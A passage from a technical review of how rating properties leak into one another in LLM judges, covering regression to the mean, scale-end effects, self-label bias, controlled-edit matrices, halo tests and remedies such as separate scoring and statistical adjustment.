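None of these remedies works if the reference ratings used for the bins are unreliable. If the human accuracy rating has a reliability of 0.7, the clean judge has a tone gap of 0.27 even with infinitely narrow bins. That is almost as large as the gap from median splits with a perfect reference. The cause is the same as in the regression on human ratings.

The underlying phenomenon is regression to the mean. An extreme rating is usually partly due to luck, so an independent second rating of the same item tends to be closer to average. Sorting items by a noisy rating puts the lucky ones in the top bin and the unlucky ones in the bottom bin.

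Sorting essays by unreliable human scores can make even a perfect judge look biased. If the human scores have a reliability of 0.7, the lowest-scoring fifth of essays average 1.40 standard deviations below the mean, but their true quality averages only 0.98 below it. A judge that reported true quality would appear 0.42 standard deviations too lenient on these essays, and too severe by the same amount on the top fifth.

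Sunkavalli found a pattern of this kind on the ENEM essays, which are scored from 0 to 1000. The judges' scores averaged 62 points above the human score in the weakest fifth of essays and 216 below it in the strongest fifth. The judges may compress the scale by avoiding very low and very high scores, but regression to the mean would produce a similar pattern.

To separate the two explanations, he used the ASAP essays, which two human raters had scored independently. He sorted the essays into bins by the first rater's scores and measured how far each judge's scores were from the second rater's. The second rater's errors don't depend on an essay's bin, so a judge that doesn't compress the scale should be equally far from that rater in every bin. As a placebo, he also calculated how the difference between the two human raters' scores changed across the bins.

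| ASAP set | Score range | Judges' median slope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −0.72 | Compression for all 11 judges |
| 2 | – | – | No compression |
| 7 | 12 | −3.28 | Compression for all 11 judges |
| 8 | 25 | +2.04 | The opposite of compression |

On sets 1 and 7, the placebo slopes were positive, so the procedure didn't create the negative slopes. We should expect a positive placebo slope, because the first rater's errors help determine the bins. Sunkavalli labelled this analysis exploratory and concluded that compression is real on some sets of essays and that the ENEM figures are upper bounds.

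The same design can test for leakage if one human panel's accuracy ratings determine the bins and a second panel also rates accuracy. If the second panel rates the confident answers within a bin as more accurate, the bin may not have held accuracy fixed. With a reliability of 0.7 for each panel and very narrow bins, the second panel's tone gap would be 0.29. The clean judge's gap of 0.27 is no larger, so it isn't evidence of leakage, while the leaky judge's gap would be 0.64. This check can miss leakage if the second panel also responds to tone, because its gap would then be partly leakage and a judge with the same bias would look clean.

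### The ends of the rating scale

A judge that adds 2 points for confident wording can add only 1 to an answer that already deserves 9 out of 10. If hesitant answers receive 3 when inaccurate and 9 when accurate, confident ones receive 5 and 10. The tone gap is 2 points at low accuracy and 1 point at high accuracy, so the grid shows an interaction between tone and accuracy even though the judge's underlying response to tone is constant. Researchers call this a ceiling effect, or a floor effect at the bottom of the scale.

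Judges can use the top score very often. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated 2,284 items from six benchmarks on various scales. On a scale from 1.0 to 2.0, it gave 82.1% of them the maximum. Many of the items may have deserved full marks, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because on a scale from 3.7 to 4.7 the most common score was 4.6, at 32.9%. Positive leakage can't show up among items already at the maximum, because no property can raise their ratings further.

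*CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far language models reinforce users' one-sided emotional attachment to them, shows how a judge that rarely uses the bottom of the scale can distort a comparison. Its pre-registered tests, run with two judges, subtract control scores from treatment scores. Judge A's control scores averaged 0.289, while those of Judge B, which rarely gave a 0, averaged 1.207. The effects were negative in 1 of 24 cells with Judge A and 8 of 24 with Judge B. They fell most under Judge B where Judge A's control scores were lowest, as expected if Judge B in effect started the scale at 1. The two judges still ranked the tested models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98, so a researcher who checked only the ranking would have missed the problem.

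Evaluators can check for scale-end effects by repeating the analysis on items away from the ends. Kapetanovic and colleagues did this for the effect of a prior score in the prompt. They tested whether the shift in each judge's rating for each task depended on how far the baseline rating was from the maximum of 5. Ratings fell about 0.21 points further for each point closer to the maximum. But 50 of the 60 combinations of judge and task away from the ceiling still showed a fall, with an average of 0.227 points, so the ceiling couldn't account for the whole effect.

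A Tobit model corrects for the ends of the scale. It assumes that each rating reflects an underlying score without limits, so a 10 means only that this score was at least 10. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used a two-sided version, which treats both ends this way, to check whether ceiling effects had hidden changes in people's attitudes, and found no evidence that they had. For a leakage test, the underlying score would depend on accuracy, confidence and their product. The correction relies on assumptions about how scores are distributed beyond the ends of the scale, where there are no data to check them.

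The middle of the scale can also cause trouble, because the step from 3 to 4 may not represent the same improvement as the step from 8 to 9. Yamauchi points out in *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* (2020) that the difference between two ratings on such a scale isn't well defined. An interaction is a difference between differences, so it depends heavily on how the researcher spaces the scores.

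Suppose confident wording raises the share of inaccurate answers that a judge accepts from 50% to 73%, and the share of accurate answers from 90% to 96%. The effects differ in percentage points (23 and 6), but both are about 1 in log-odds, the logarithm of the share accepted divided by the share rejected, so there is no interaction on that scale. *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios* (Lee and Lee, 2025) recommends logit models, which work in log-odds, or Poisson models for limited outcomes of this kind. *Rating the Raters* (2026) fits interactions between nine models and ten rated items in log-odds, as part of a Rasch model, and finds 30 of the 90 terms significant. The same kind of model could include a term for the interaction of accuracy and confidence.

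Some interactions don't depend on how the scores are spaced. If tone makes no difference to accurate answers but raises the ratings of inaccurate ones, no rescaling that keeps the scores in order can make the two effects equal. The conditional judge's ratings follow this pattern, and they average 7 for accurate answers, well below the ceiling. This pattern is much better evidence of leakage at low accuracy than tone gaps of 2 and 1 would be.

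### Assigning one of the two factors

Bins make items comparable, which is unnecessary if each item can serve as its own comparison. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) examined whether peer reviews written with a language model's help are more lenient towards papers written with such help. It compared the ratings from human and model-assisted reviews of the same paper. The model-assisted reviews were 0.340 points higher for model-assisted papers and 0.244 points higher for human ones. The difference between these gaps, 0.096, is the interaction, and its p-value of 0.058 makes it weak evidence of extra leniency. Comparing reviews of the same paper holds its quality fixed, but reviewers chose whether to use a model, and those who did may have differed from the others in leniency or expertise.

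*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did assign one of the factors. It tested whether judges favour work labelled as their own, whoever produced it. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200 prewritten sentences, which kept differences in writing style out of the comparison. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 for originality, dimensionality (how far the elements depend on one another), coherence and tellability.

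After a round of rating without labels, Chae and colleagues formed 40 pairs for each judge, each pairing one of the judge's own selections with one by another model. In the unlabeled round, the judge had rated the two within 0.25 points of each other on average and within 1 point on each dimension. The judge then rated every selection under each of two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model". The table gives the average ratings.

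| Actual source | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 | 0.42 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 | 0.43 |

They fitted the model

score = β₀ + β_L × label + β_A × source + β_LA × label × source + e

with additional terms for differences between judges and between selections. If label and source are 1 for "own" and 0 for "other", the three coefficients follow from the table. The label coefficient β_L is 4.91 − 4.48 = 0.43. The source coefficient β_A is 4.50 − 4.48 = 0.02, and the interaction β_LA is 0.42 − 0.43 = −0.01. Only the label coefficient is significantly different from zero.

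The evidence for the label effect is strong because each selection appeared under both labels. Quality can't differ between the two conditions, so this comparison needs no bins or reference rating. A researcher can't test tone this way, because changing the tone changes the text.

The source coefficient is much weaker evidence. Nobody can assign who made a selection, so Chae and colleagues matched on the judge's own earlier ratings. Those ratings would already include any preference the judge had for its own selections, so matching on them would remove it. Chae and colleagues treat the near-zero coefficient as a check that the matching worked. It shouldn't be read as evidence that judges have no preference for their own work. Matching on noisy ratings also brings back regression to the mean.

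The label coefficient also doesn't show whether an effect is one-sided. Compared with the round without labels, Claude Opus 4.7 rated selections 0.275 points higher when told they were its own and about the same when told they were another model's. GPT-5.5 barely changed its ratings for selections labelled as its own, but lowered them by 0.340 for those labelled as another model's. The gap between the labels is about 0.3 for both judges, so one coefficient would make them look alike. Six of the ten judges shifted in both directions. Mistral Large 3, which averaged about 6 out of 7 without labels, raised its ratings by only 0.081 for selections labelled as its own, possibly because it had little room to raise them.

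Chae and colleagues repeated the labelled experiment with research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. On scales from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised ratings of novelty by 0.244, excitement by 0.206 and overall quality by 0.196, but lowered feasibility by 0.116. A more favourable general impression should have raised all four ratings, so it can't be the only way the label affects them.

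## What do edits that change one property at a time show?

Changing an answer's tone is harder than attaching a label to it, but an editor can rewrite the answer in another tone without changing its claims. The two Sydney answers from the opening example make the same claims in different tones, so any consistent difference between their accuracy ratings is leakage.

Suppose the editor changes an answer's confidence from B to B′ without affecting its accuracy. By the equation J = aA + bB + e, the accuracy rating changes by

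J′ − J = b(B′ − B) + (e′ − e)

Accuracy is no longer in the equation, so the researcher needs no reference rating of it, and an unreliable reference can't create false leakage. The true correlation between accuracy and tone doesn't matter, because each answer is compared with an edited version of itself. Random error averages out over many pairs. If an edit raises confidence by one standard deviation, the leaky judge's rating rises by 0.3 on average. With 100 pairs and independent errors, that average would be nearly four standard errors from zero. The judge should rate each version in a separate call, since a judge that sees both may rate the contrast between them.

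### A matrix of edits and ratings

The results for several properties form a matrix with one row per edit and one column per rating. The table shows invented results for a clean judge whose rubric counts grammaticality as part of fluency.

| Edit | Grammaticality rating | Fluency rating | Accuracy rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspell some words | −2.0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Repeat some phrases | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
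| Change a fact | 0 | 0 | −2.0 |

With a judge without leakage, an edit changes only the rating of the edited property and the ratings of any properties that include it. Misspellings, for example, should lower the fluency rating because fluency includes spelling. Repeated phrases should not change the grammaticality rating, since they break no rule of grammar. Any other change is leakage from the edited property into the rated one. If changing a fact lowered the fluency rating, accuracy would be leaking into fluency.

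Edits differ in strength. For example, misspelling ten words does more damage than misspelling two. So it is best to compare each change in a row with the one on the diagonal, which is the change in the rating of the edited property.

Hu and colleagues built a large matrix of this kind in 2024. They arranged 11 criteria in a hierarchy, with overall quality at the top. Readability, for example, includes fluency, which includes grammaticality. They designed 18 kinds of edit, each meant to damage one criterion and the broader criteria above it, and applied every edit to a set of 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus rated the originals and the edited versions from 1 to 5, although GPT-4 rated only a fifth of them to save money.

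The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average rating fell for six of the edits. Bold marks the criteria that each edit should affect according to the hierarchy.

| Edit | Grammaticality | Fluency | Coherence | Simplicity | No contradictions | No unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | **3.65** | **3.27** | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.22 | 0.48 |
| Words in the wrong order | **3.36** | **2.97** | 1.74 | 1.54 | 1.32 | 0.59 |
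| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.54 | **3.68** | 3.41 |
| Wrong people or things | 2.11 | 1.97 | 1.91 | 1.58 | **2.91** | 2.64 |
| An extra, unsupported sentence | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.23 | **1.01** |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.17 | **0.15** | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The clearest leakage is from factual conflict into grammaticality. Edits that made a summary contradict its source lowered its grammaticality rating by 2.78 points, about three-quarters as much as they lowered its rating for contradictions, even though the prompt told the judge to assess grammar "regardless of its content and meaning". The edits are unlikely to have caused this by introducing grammatical errors. In the paper's example, the edited summary wrongly says that a man called Brian recommends Apple over Samsung, but its sentences are grammatical.

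Spelling mistakes leaked less, lowering the coherence rating about a third as much as they lowered the grammaticality rating. The unsupported sentence hardly leaked, lowering the grammaticality rating by only 0.04. If a general impression influenced every rating, we would expect each kind of damage to affect the other ratings too. GPT-3.5's ratings look more like the salient-dimension model, with contradiction as the salient attribute. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the unsupported sentence also lowered the rating of its own criterion less and may have been too mild to change an overall impression.

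Putting sentences in the wrong order lowered the coherence rating by only 0.15. The judge barely responded to the edit, so the small numbers in that row don't show that it rates the properties separately.

GPT-4 detected the intended damage better than GPT-3.5 did, but its ratings of the criteria that should have stayed the same moved more. Prometheus did worst on both counts. GPT-4's larger shifts may partly reflect a stronger reaction to edits in general, since its rating of overall quality fell further than GPT-3.5's after each of the 18 edits. Deleting a sentence, for example, lowered GPT-4's rating by 0.77 points and GPT-3.5's by 0.10.

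Hu and colleagues also had 40 annotators compare original and edited texts to check which criteria each edit should affect. When the annotators had detailed definitions, their verdicts matched the hierarchy in 94.4% of cases. One disagreement concerned conflicting facts, which the annotators also counted as unsupported content, so the 3.41 in the table may be legitimate. The annotators saw edits of only four texts, so their verdicts support the design of the edits more than the quality of the thousands of edits that the judges rated.

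Nobody appears to have published a matrix like this for judges from 2025 or 2026, so the size of these effects in current models is unknown.

### Adding an unrelated attribute

An experimenter can also add something irrelevant to a text without changing the original wording. This design follows the classic halo experiments, in which people learn that someone is attractive and then rate that person's intelligence.

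Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, included such a test among 30 biases. A model rated one attribute of something, such as a business asset, on a seven-point scale. In the treatment version, the description also presented a separate attribute as good or bad. GPT-4o adapted the test to 200 management scenarios, with five tests for each. In its simplest form, the bias score is

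m = k(a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the ratings in the two versions and k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a shift in the direction of the halo is positive. If a favourable attribute raises a rating from 4 to 6, the score is 2/6, or 0.33.

The average halo score for 20 models was 0.34, compared with −0.02 for random answers. Every model had a positive average, from 0.14 for Llama 3.2 1B to 0.53 for WizardLM-2 8x22B, and GPT-4o scored 0.33. All these models are now old. The score can't be converted into points, because a two-point rise gives 0.50 when it is from 2 to 4 but only 0.29 when it is from 5 to 7.

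The larger problem is that the added attribute may be relevant. If a description contains little evidence about a supplier's punctuality, it may be reasonable to infer punctuality partly from the quality of its products, which would be only the weak form of halo. A test for the strong form should use a description with enough evidence to judge punctuality directly.

*Blinded by Context* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this by giving judges a complete résumé. The researchers created medium- and low-quality résumés for three jobs and had models answer ten rating questions about each applicant's education, skills, experience and personal fit. The models then rated the same résumés with a description of a hobby, a photograph in the style of social media or a five-second video added. The researchers generated the photographs to keep the same face in different settings. The table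 shows the smallest and largest average changes in the sum of the ten ratings across hobbies or settings.

| Judge | Added material | Change in total score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hobby text | −4.7 to −0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Hobby text | +0.1 to +1.2 |
| GPT-4o | Hobby text | −0.3 to +1.0 |
| GPT-4o | Photograph | −0.2 to +1.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | Photograph | +0.3 to +2.6 |
| InternVL2.5 26B | Photograph | −0.8 to −0.6 |
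| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | Photograph | +3.5 to +5.7 |

The largest increase, 5.7 points, averages 0.57 per question. But every photograph raised LLaVA-OneVision's total by at least 3.5 points, so the presence of any photograph may account for most of the increase. A control with a blank or neutral image would have shown how much. GPT-4o's total depended more on the setting, rising by 1.9 points for a portrait in an office and hardly at all for a picture of someone playing music. Some professional settings may also be weakly relevant, since a photograph of an applicant at a whiteboard could suggest relevant experience.

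The effects were weakest for education, where the résumé gave the clearest evidence. Unrelated text influenced education ratings less than it influenced ratings of experience and communication, and GPT-4o's education ratings showed no halo effect from either text or photographs. This fits the idea that judges use irrelevant material mainly to fill gaps in the evidence.

Kim and colleagues measured how much of the judge's written explanation had no counterpart in the résumé, and counted a change in rating as a halo effect only if this measure fully accounted for it. By this rule, GPT-4o's increase of 1.7 points for a studio portrait is a halo effect, but GPT-4o mini's increase of 2.6 is not. The rule is unsuitable for measuring leakage because it assumes that the explanation reveals what affected the rating. It also treats the unaccounted-for part of the change as zero if that part is statistically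 insignificant, which is more likely with a small sample. If the added material is irrelevant, the whole change in rating is leakage, regardless of the judge's explanation.

### Invariance and sensitivity

A judge that gives every answer a 7 would pass all the tests so far, because editing an answer's tone never changes its accuracy rating. But replacing every fact with a falsehood wouldn't change the rating either.

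*A Judge Should Know What Changed* therefore proposes reporting two numbers:

- Invariance, S, is the share of edits that should not change the verdict and don't.
- Sensitivity, R, is the share of edits that should change the verdict and do.

The judge that always gives a 7 has perfect invariance (S = 1) but no sensitivity (R = 0), while a judge that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. The paper keeps the two numbers separate because averaging them would give both judges 0.5. Neither number limits the other, so even perfect invariance is no evidence of sensitivity.

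The paper measured both for judges deciding whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Edits to scope make a claim cover more cases, and edits to strength make it more definite about the same cases. For example, in the invented claim "The drug may lower blood pressure in men over 60", changing "men over 60" to "adults" widens the scope, and changing "may lower" to "lowers" increases the strength. Control edits changed only the formatting, the level of formality or the order of the clauses.

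A lenient judge would tend to have high invariance and low sensitivity, and an overreactive one the reverse. To compare them fairly, the researchers asked every judge for a graded score and compared the judges at cut-offs that gave each an S of at least 0.90.

| Judge | S | R | R, scope edits | R, strength edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
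| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

The judges changed their verdicts after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim, compared with 5.5% of the control edits. They therefore responded somewhat to the content, but even the most sensitive judge missed more than two in five changes. The results cover four domains, and the judges are mostly small, inexpensive models, so a frontier model might do better.

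Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave the same grade to the same item only 41% of the time. But that instability can't explain much of its sensitivity, because it would also have changed verdicts after the control edits, and only 8.3% of those verdicts changed.

The difference of 0.121 between scope and strength edits has a 95% interval from 0.052 to 0.189. It was positive for all seven judges, although for Llama 4 Scout it was only 0.003. The individual edits overlap more than the averages suggest:

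| Edit | Type | R |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier (for example, "some" to "all") | Scope | 0.445 |
| Extend the claim to a related field | Scope | 0.445 |
| Remove a condition | Strength | 0.379 |
| Present one observation as a general fact | Scope | 0.358 |
| Widen the population | Scope | 0.299 |
| Add an intensifier, such as "markedly" | Strength | 0.235 |
| Remove a hedge | Strength | 0.210 |

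The split between scope and strength explains 40% of the variation among these seven edits, while a grouping the researchers found after seeing the results explains 50%. It is therefore safer to say that judges often miss small words of degree and doubt than that they are generally poor at noticing changes in strength. According to the abstract, pressure to be accurate affects scope and strength in opposite ways, but the body of the paper lists that effect as not yet measured.

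The result for hedges complicates any test of leakage from tone. If an editor removes "may" and the accuracy rating stays the same, the judge could be correctly unaffected by the tone, or it could have failed to detect that the claim became stronger. To distinguish these, the test needs some edits that change the tone but not the claim, such as adding "It is beyond dispute that" to a claim already stated as fact, and separate edits that change how true the claim is.

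S can also understate leakage because it counts only changes of verdict. Suppose a judge adds one point to every confident answer, an answer passes at 6 out of 10, and ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 10. Only answers that would have received a 5 change verdict, so S is 0.90 despite a full point of leakage. For ratings on a scale, evaluators should report the average change in each direction alongside S and R.

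### Edits that change more than one thing

The main objection to these experiments is that edits rarely change only one property. If an edit changes tone by ΔB and also changes accuracy by ΔA, the rating changes by bΔB + aΔA. The clean judge has b = 0 and a = 0.78, so an edit to tone that accidentally lowers accuracy by 0.2 standard deviations lowers the rating by 0.16. This drop looks like leakage from tone, although the judge is correctly responding to the lower accuracy.

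One of Hu and colleagues' edits may have this problem. It added unsupported details to a sentence and lowered GPT-3.5's simplicity rating by 1.10 points. In the paper's example, the details are extra clauses, which do make a sentence less simple.

The problem also arose in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. The researchers wanted control edits that made a sentence longer without changing its claim. The model that wrote them kept adding phrases like "as is well known", which sound like padding but add a new claim. Most annotators saw a change in the claim in 67.4% of a first batch of 46 pairs. Rewriting the prompt three times didn't solve this. A program that checked for a fixed list of such phrases reduced the figure to 10.9%.

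When an edit makes an unwanted change that can be measured, a researcher can test whether that change explains the result. In this study, scope edits tended to lengthen sentences and strength edits tended to shorten them, so length might have caused the difference in sensitivity. Among edits that lengthened a sentence, sensitivity was still 0.149 higher for scope edits than for strength edits, and among edits that shortened one, it was 0.073 higher.

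A less visible problem is that a language model asked to make a hesitant answer confident will probably also correct its grammar, vary its vocabulary and tidy its structure. The rewrite then differs from the original in these ways as well as in tone. Reber and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *RATE*, a method for measuring which properties a reward model (a model trained to score answers) responds to. They rewrite the answer a second time to restore the original tone, then compare the two rewrites instead of comparing the first rewrite with the original.

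Here are invented accuracy ratings for one hesitant answer:

| Version | Tone | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Hesitant | 5.0 |
| Rewritten once | Confident | 6.1 |
| Rewritten twice | Hesitant | 5.8 |

The measured effect is 1.1 points between the original and the first rewrite, but only 0.3 between the two rewrites. Both rewrites have been through the model, so the other 0.8 points come from the rewriting itself.

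The cancellation is exact only if the second pass adds no further polish. Suppose the extra polish raises the rating by p points. The version in the answer's original style gets this polish, so the estimate for an edit of one standard deviation is b − p for answers that start out hesitant and b + p for answers that start out confident. Averaging equal numbers of both kinds gives b, provided p is the same in each direction.

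Even then, the double rewrite can't remove errors that always accompany the change in tone. If the model drops a caveat whenever it makes an answer confident and adds one whenever it makes an answer hesitant, the two rewrites differ in content as well as tone, so someone has to read the pairs to check for such differences.

People are better suited than another model to checking whether an edit changed the intended property. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, a model checked that each edit preserved the facts. When the researchers also asked it whether the edited sentence claimed more than the original, it detected only 24.1% of the scope edits and 8.8% of the strength edits. An earlier version of the procedure discarded every edit the model failed to detect, and this filter rejected all 12 strength edits it checked. A test built that way would contain only changes that models can already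 detect, so it would overstate the judges' sensitivity.

Human annotators therefore made the final decision. An edit entered the analysis only if most of them agreed that it had the intended effect on the claim, and if agreement on that kind of edit was at least 75%. Of the 288 edits meant to change a claim, 246 passed. The failures were concentrated among the 45 edits that presented a single observation as a general fact, only 26 of which changed the claim.

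The researchers also used separate model families to write, check and judge the edits. A judge from the same family as the editor may favour the editor's style or miss the same changes the editor would miss. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 wrote 14 of the 18 kinds of edit, produced or improved most of the original texts, and served as one of the judges. A program made the other four by fixed rules, including the spelling mistakes and the misplaced words, so the leakage from those two into GPT-3.5's coherence ratings can't come from the style of a rewriting model.

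### When edited items tell little about natural ones

Edits often change a property by more than natural answers differ in it. If an edit raises confidence by three standard deviations, the leaky judge's accuracy rating rises by 0.9. But two natural answers picked at random differ in confidence by only about 1.1 standard deviations on average, which changes the rating by 0.34. Researchers should therefore measure how far each edit moved the property and report the effect per standard deviation of that property in natural answers.

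That conversion assumes the effect is proportional to the size of the edit. Using mild and strong versions of each edit would reveal a threshold.

The quality of the original text also matters. Hu and colleagues damaged texts that GPT-3.5 had rated close to 5 on every criterion, so their results show the effect of one flaw in an otherwise excellent text. Another spelling mistake may affect the coherence rating less in a mediocre text that already has many flaws. Improving the highly rated texts would hide any leakage, because their ratings have little room to rise.

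Some properties can't be changed with a small edit. An editor can remove a hedge from a sentence, but making an essay more original or its argument more convincing means rewriting much of it. Short claims with obvious hedges are the easiest to edit, so these experiments probably overrepresent them, while in practice judges often rate long answers.

Leakage may depend on how much the judge knows. A judge that knows Australia's capital has little reason to rely on tone, but it might do so for an obscure medical claim that it can't check. Editing only answers to easy questions would then understate the leakage in practice. The safest choice is to edit a random sample of the answers that the judge will rate. A regression on the unedited answers provides a second estimate that avoids errors from poor edits but needs reliable reference ratings.

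## What reduces leakage?

A researcher who finds leakage can ask for fewer ratings per call, rewrite the prompt, correct the scores afterwards or train a different judge. Much of the evidence on these remedies concerns accuracy, reliability or the correlation between scores, which are only indirectly related to leakage.

### Separate and joint scoring

Rating each criterion in a separate call keeps the judge's earlier ratings from influencing later ones. Sunkavalli tried this on 125 essays with the six judges in his cheapest price tier, using one call for each of the five competencies, or 3,750 calls in all. The median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges showed a reduction. At the study's average price per call, the test would have cost about $16.

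This is direct evidence that separate scoring makes ratings less alike, but it comes from an exploratory test, and less similar ratings aren't necessarily more accurate. Random error could also explain part of the fall in correlation. Each separate score came from a single call, so if the joint scores were averages of three calls, they contained less random error and would correlate more strongly for that reason alone. This would explain the entire fall only if the reliability of the residuals from a single call were as low as about 0.27.

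Separate scoring seems to make little difference to accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared joint and separate scoring in 27 cases, using three judges and nine sets of items with human labels. The two modes were equally accurate to within 5 percentage points in 16 cases, and 7 were inconclusive. Joint scoring was significantly better in two cases and separate scoring in the other two. Only the two gains from joint scoring remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Both were about 6 points, on a set of essays by language learners.

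| Judge | Cost of separate scoring, relative to joint | Verdicts that differ between the modes | Verdicts that differ when joint scoring is repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.8 | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.8 | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.2 | 22.6% | 12.1% |

The modes disagreed more often than two identical joint runs did, so changing the mode probably altered some verdicts without making them better or worse overall. An unannounced model update could also have contributed, since the runs were eight days apart. The leaky and clean judges showed that judges can be equally accurate and still differ in leakage.

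When Luna scored all the traits of the learner essays together, its accuracy fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion but rose from 12.0% to 26.0% on vocabulary. This may reflect a halo effect, in which joint scoring pulls the ratings of different traits toward one another, but changes in accuracy alone can't confirm it.

Scoring each property in a separate call can't remove leakage caused by the text itself. Every call contains the same essay, so polished prose can create a favourable impression each time. Suppose that one standard deviation of fluency raises the accuracy rating by 0.2 through this general impression, and by a further 0.1 because the fluency rating is already in the context. Separate calls would reduce the leakage from 0.3 to 0.2. Leakage from length would also remain, since the essay is the same length in every call.

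Separate scoring can also introduce errors. Li and colleagues found that when judges scored role-play dialogues one dimension at a time, they no longer stopped at about 15 flaws, but they began to report one or two even when there were none. If that happened in each of four calls, a perfect dialogue would lose marks for four to eight nonexistent flaws. A judge that sees only one criterion also can't recognize when a flaw belongs under another. One compromise is to include every definition in each call but ask for only one rating.

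### Sharper criteria and instructions to ignore a property

Defining two criteria more precisely helps most when their meanings overlap. For example, a rubric could specify which wording changes alter a claim and which alter only its tone. This removes a source of correlation that a researcher might mistake for leakage.

More detailed criteria do not reliably make a judge better at telling good items from bad ones. Murugadoss and colleagues found that definitions and score descriptions barely improved GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with people, on average. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that on TopicalChat, a collection of rated dialogue, more detailed criteria made the ratings less sensitive to the wording of the prompt but only marginally more reliable.

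Telling the judge to ignore a named property is easy but unreliable. GPT-3.5 lowered its grammar ratings for factual errors even though Hu and colleagues had told it to disregard content. Kapetanovic and colleagues' warning to ignore an earlier verdict worked on average in one task and failed in another. Such an instruction can also overcorrect. A judge told to disregard confident wording might start to penalise it, turning positive leakage into negative leakage.

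A scoring scheme based on deductions may reduce the influence of a general impression, because the judge has to name a specific flaw before lowering a score. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker effect of their ComplexEval edits in role-play to a scheme of this kind that also scores each dimension independently. The edits raised the success rate above its baseline by an average of 5.6 percentage points in role-play and 17.8 in creative writing, where the rubric is more holistic. They acknowledge that independent scoring takes more work.

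The comparison is weak evidence for the scheme. The texts, scales and success thresholds differed as well as the rubric, and the success rates don't isolate leakage. A proper test would score the same dialogues under both schemes.

### Subtracting the contaminating property

Statistical adjustment leaves the judge as it is and corrects its scores. An early example is length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The adjusted version fits the regression

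log-odds of a win = m + φ tanh(ΔL / s) + d

where m is the difference between the two models, ΔL the difference in length between their answers, s the standard deviation of that difference, and d an adjustment for the difficulty of the instruction. The tanh function stops extreme differences in length from dominating. Setting φ to zero gives the win rate that the regression predicts for answers of equal length.

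This regression has no separate measure of answer quality. If a model's longer answers win because they are more complete, φ will include that advantage, and setting φ to zero will remove it.

When accuracy (A) and confidence (B) correlate at 0.6, adjusting for leakage can remove legitimate signal from the ratings of both the leaky judge (0.6A + 0.3B) and the clean judge (0.78A). One adjustment regresses each judge's ratings on confidence alone and subtracts the predicted part, which is 0.66B for the leaky judge and 0.47B for the clean one. Another subtracts only the leakage, which is 0.3B for the leaky judge and nothing for the clean one. The table gives the correlation with true accuracy after each adjustment.

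| Adjustment | Leaky judge | Clean judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Subtract everything that confidence predicts | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Subtract only the leakage | 0.72 | 0.78 |

Subtracting everything that confidence predicts from the ratings is a mistake. Accurate answers in this set tend to be confident, so the ratings should correlate with confidence, but after the adjustment they no longer do. Among equally accurate answers, both judges' adjusted ratings are lower for the more confident ones.

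Even the correct adjustment lowers the leaky judge's correlation with the truth from 0.78 to 0.72, because tone carries some information about accuracy in this set, which helped offset the judge's random error. In an orthogonal set, the same adjustment raises the correlation from 0.68 to 0.72. Whether to adjust depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants the best guess about ordinary answers might keep the leakage. But if writers can get higher ratings by sounding more confident, they may start to do so whether or not they are right, and tone will stop being informative.

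Subtracting only the leakage requires a good estimate of it. Edits that change only the tone can provide one, and so can a regression on human ratings if the accuracy ratings are reliable. If they aren't, the estimate can include leakage that doesn't exist, and subtracting it would bias a previously unbiased judge against confident answers.

Calibrating a judge against human scores doesn't reduce leakage. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to correct each judge's severity. Shifting all of a judge's scores by a constant reduced the root-mean-square difference from human scores on other essays from 191 points out of 1000 to 160, and also rescaling the scores reduced it to 154. Neither correction can change the order in which a judge ranks the essays, or how much emphatic wording counts relative to accuracy.

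### Bias-bounded evaluation

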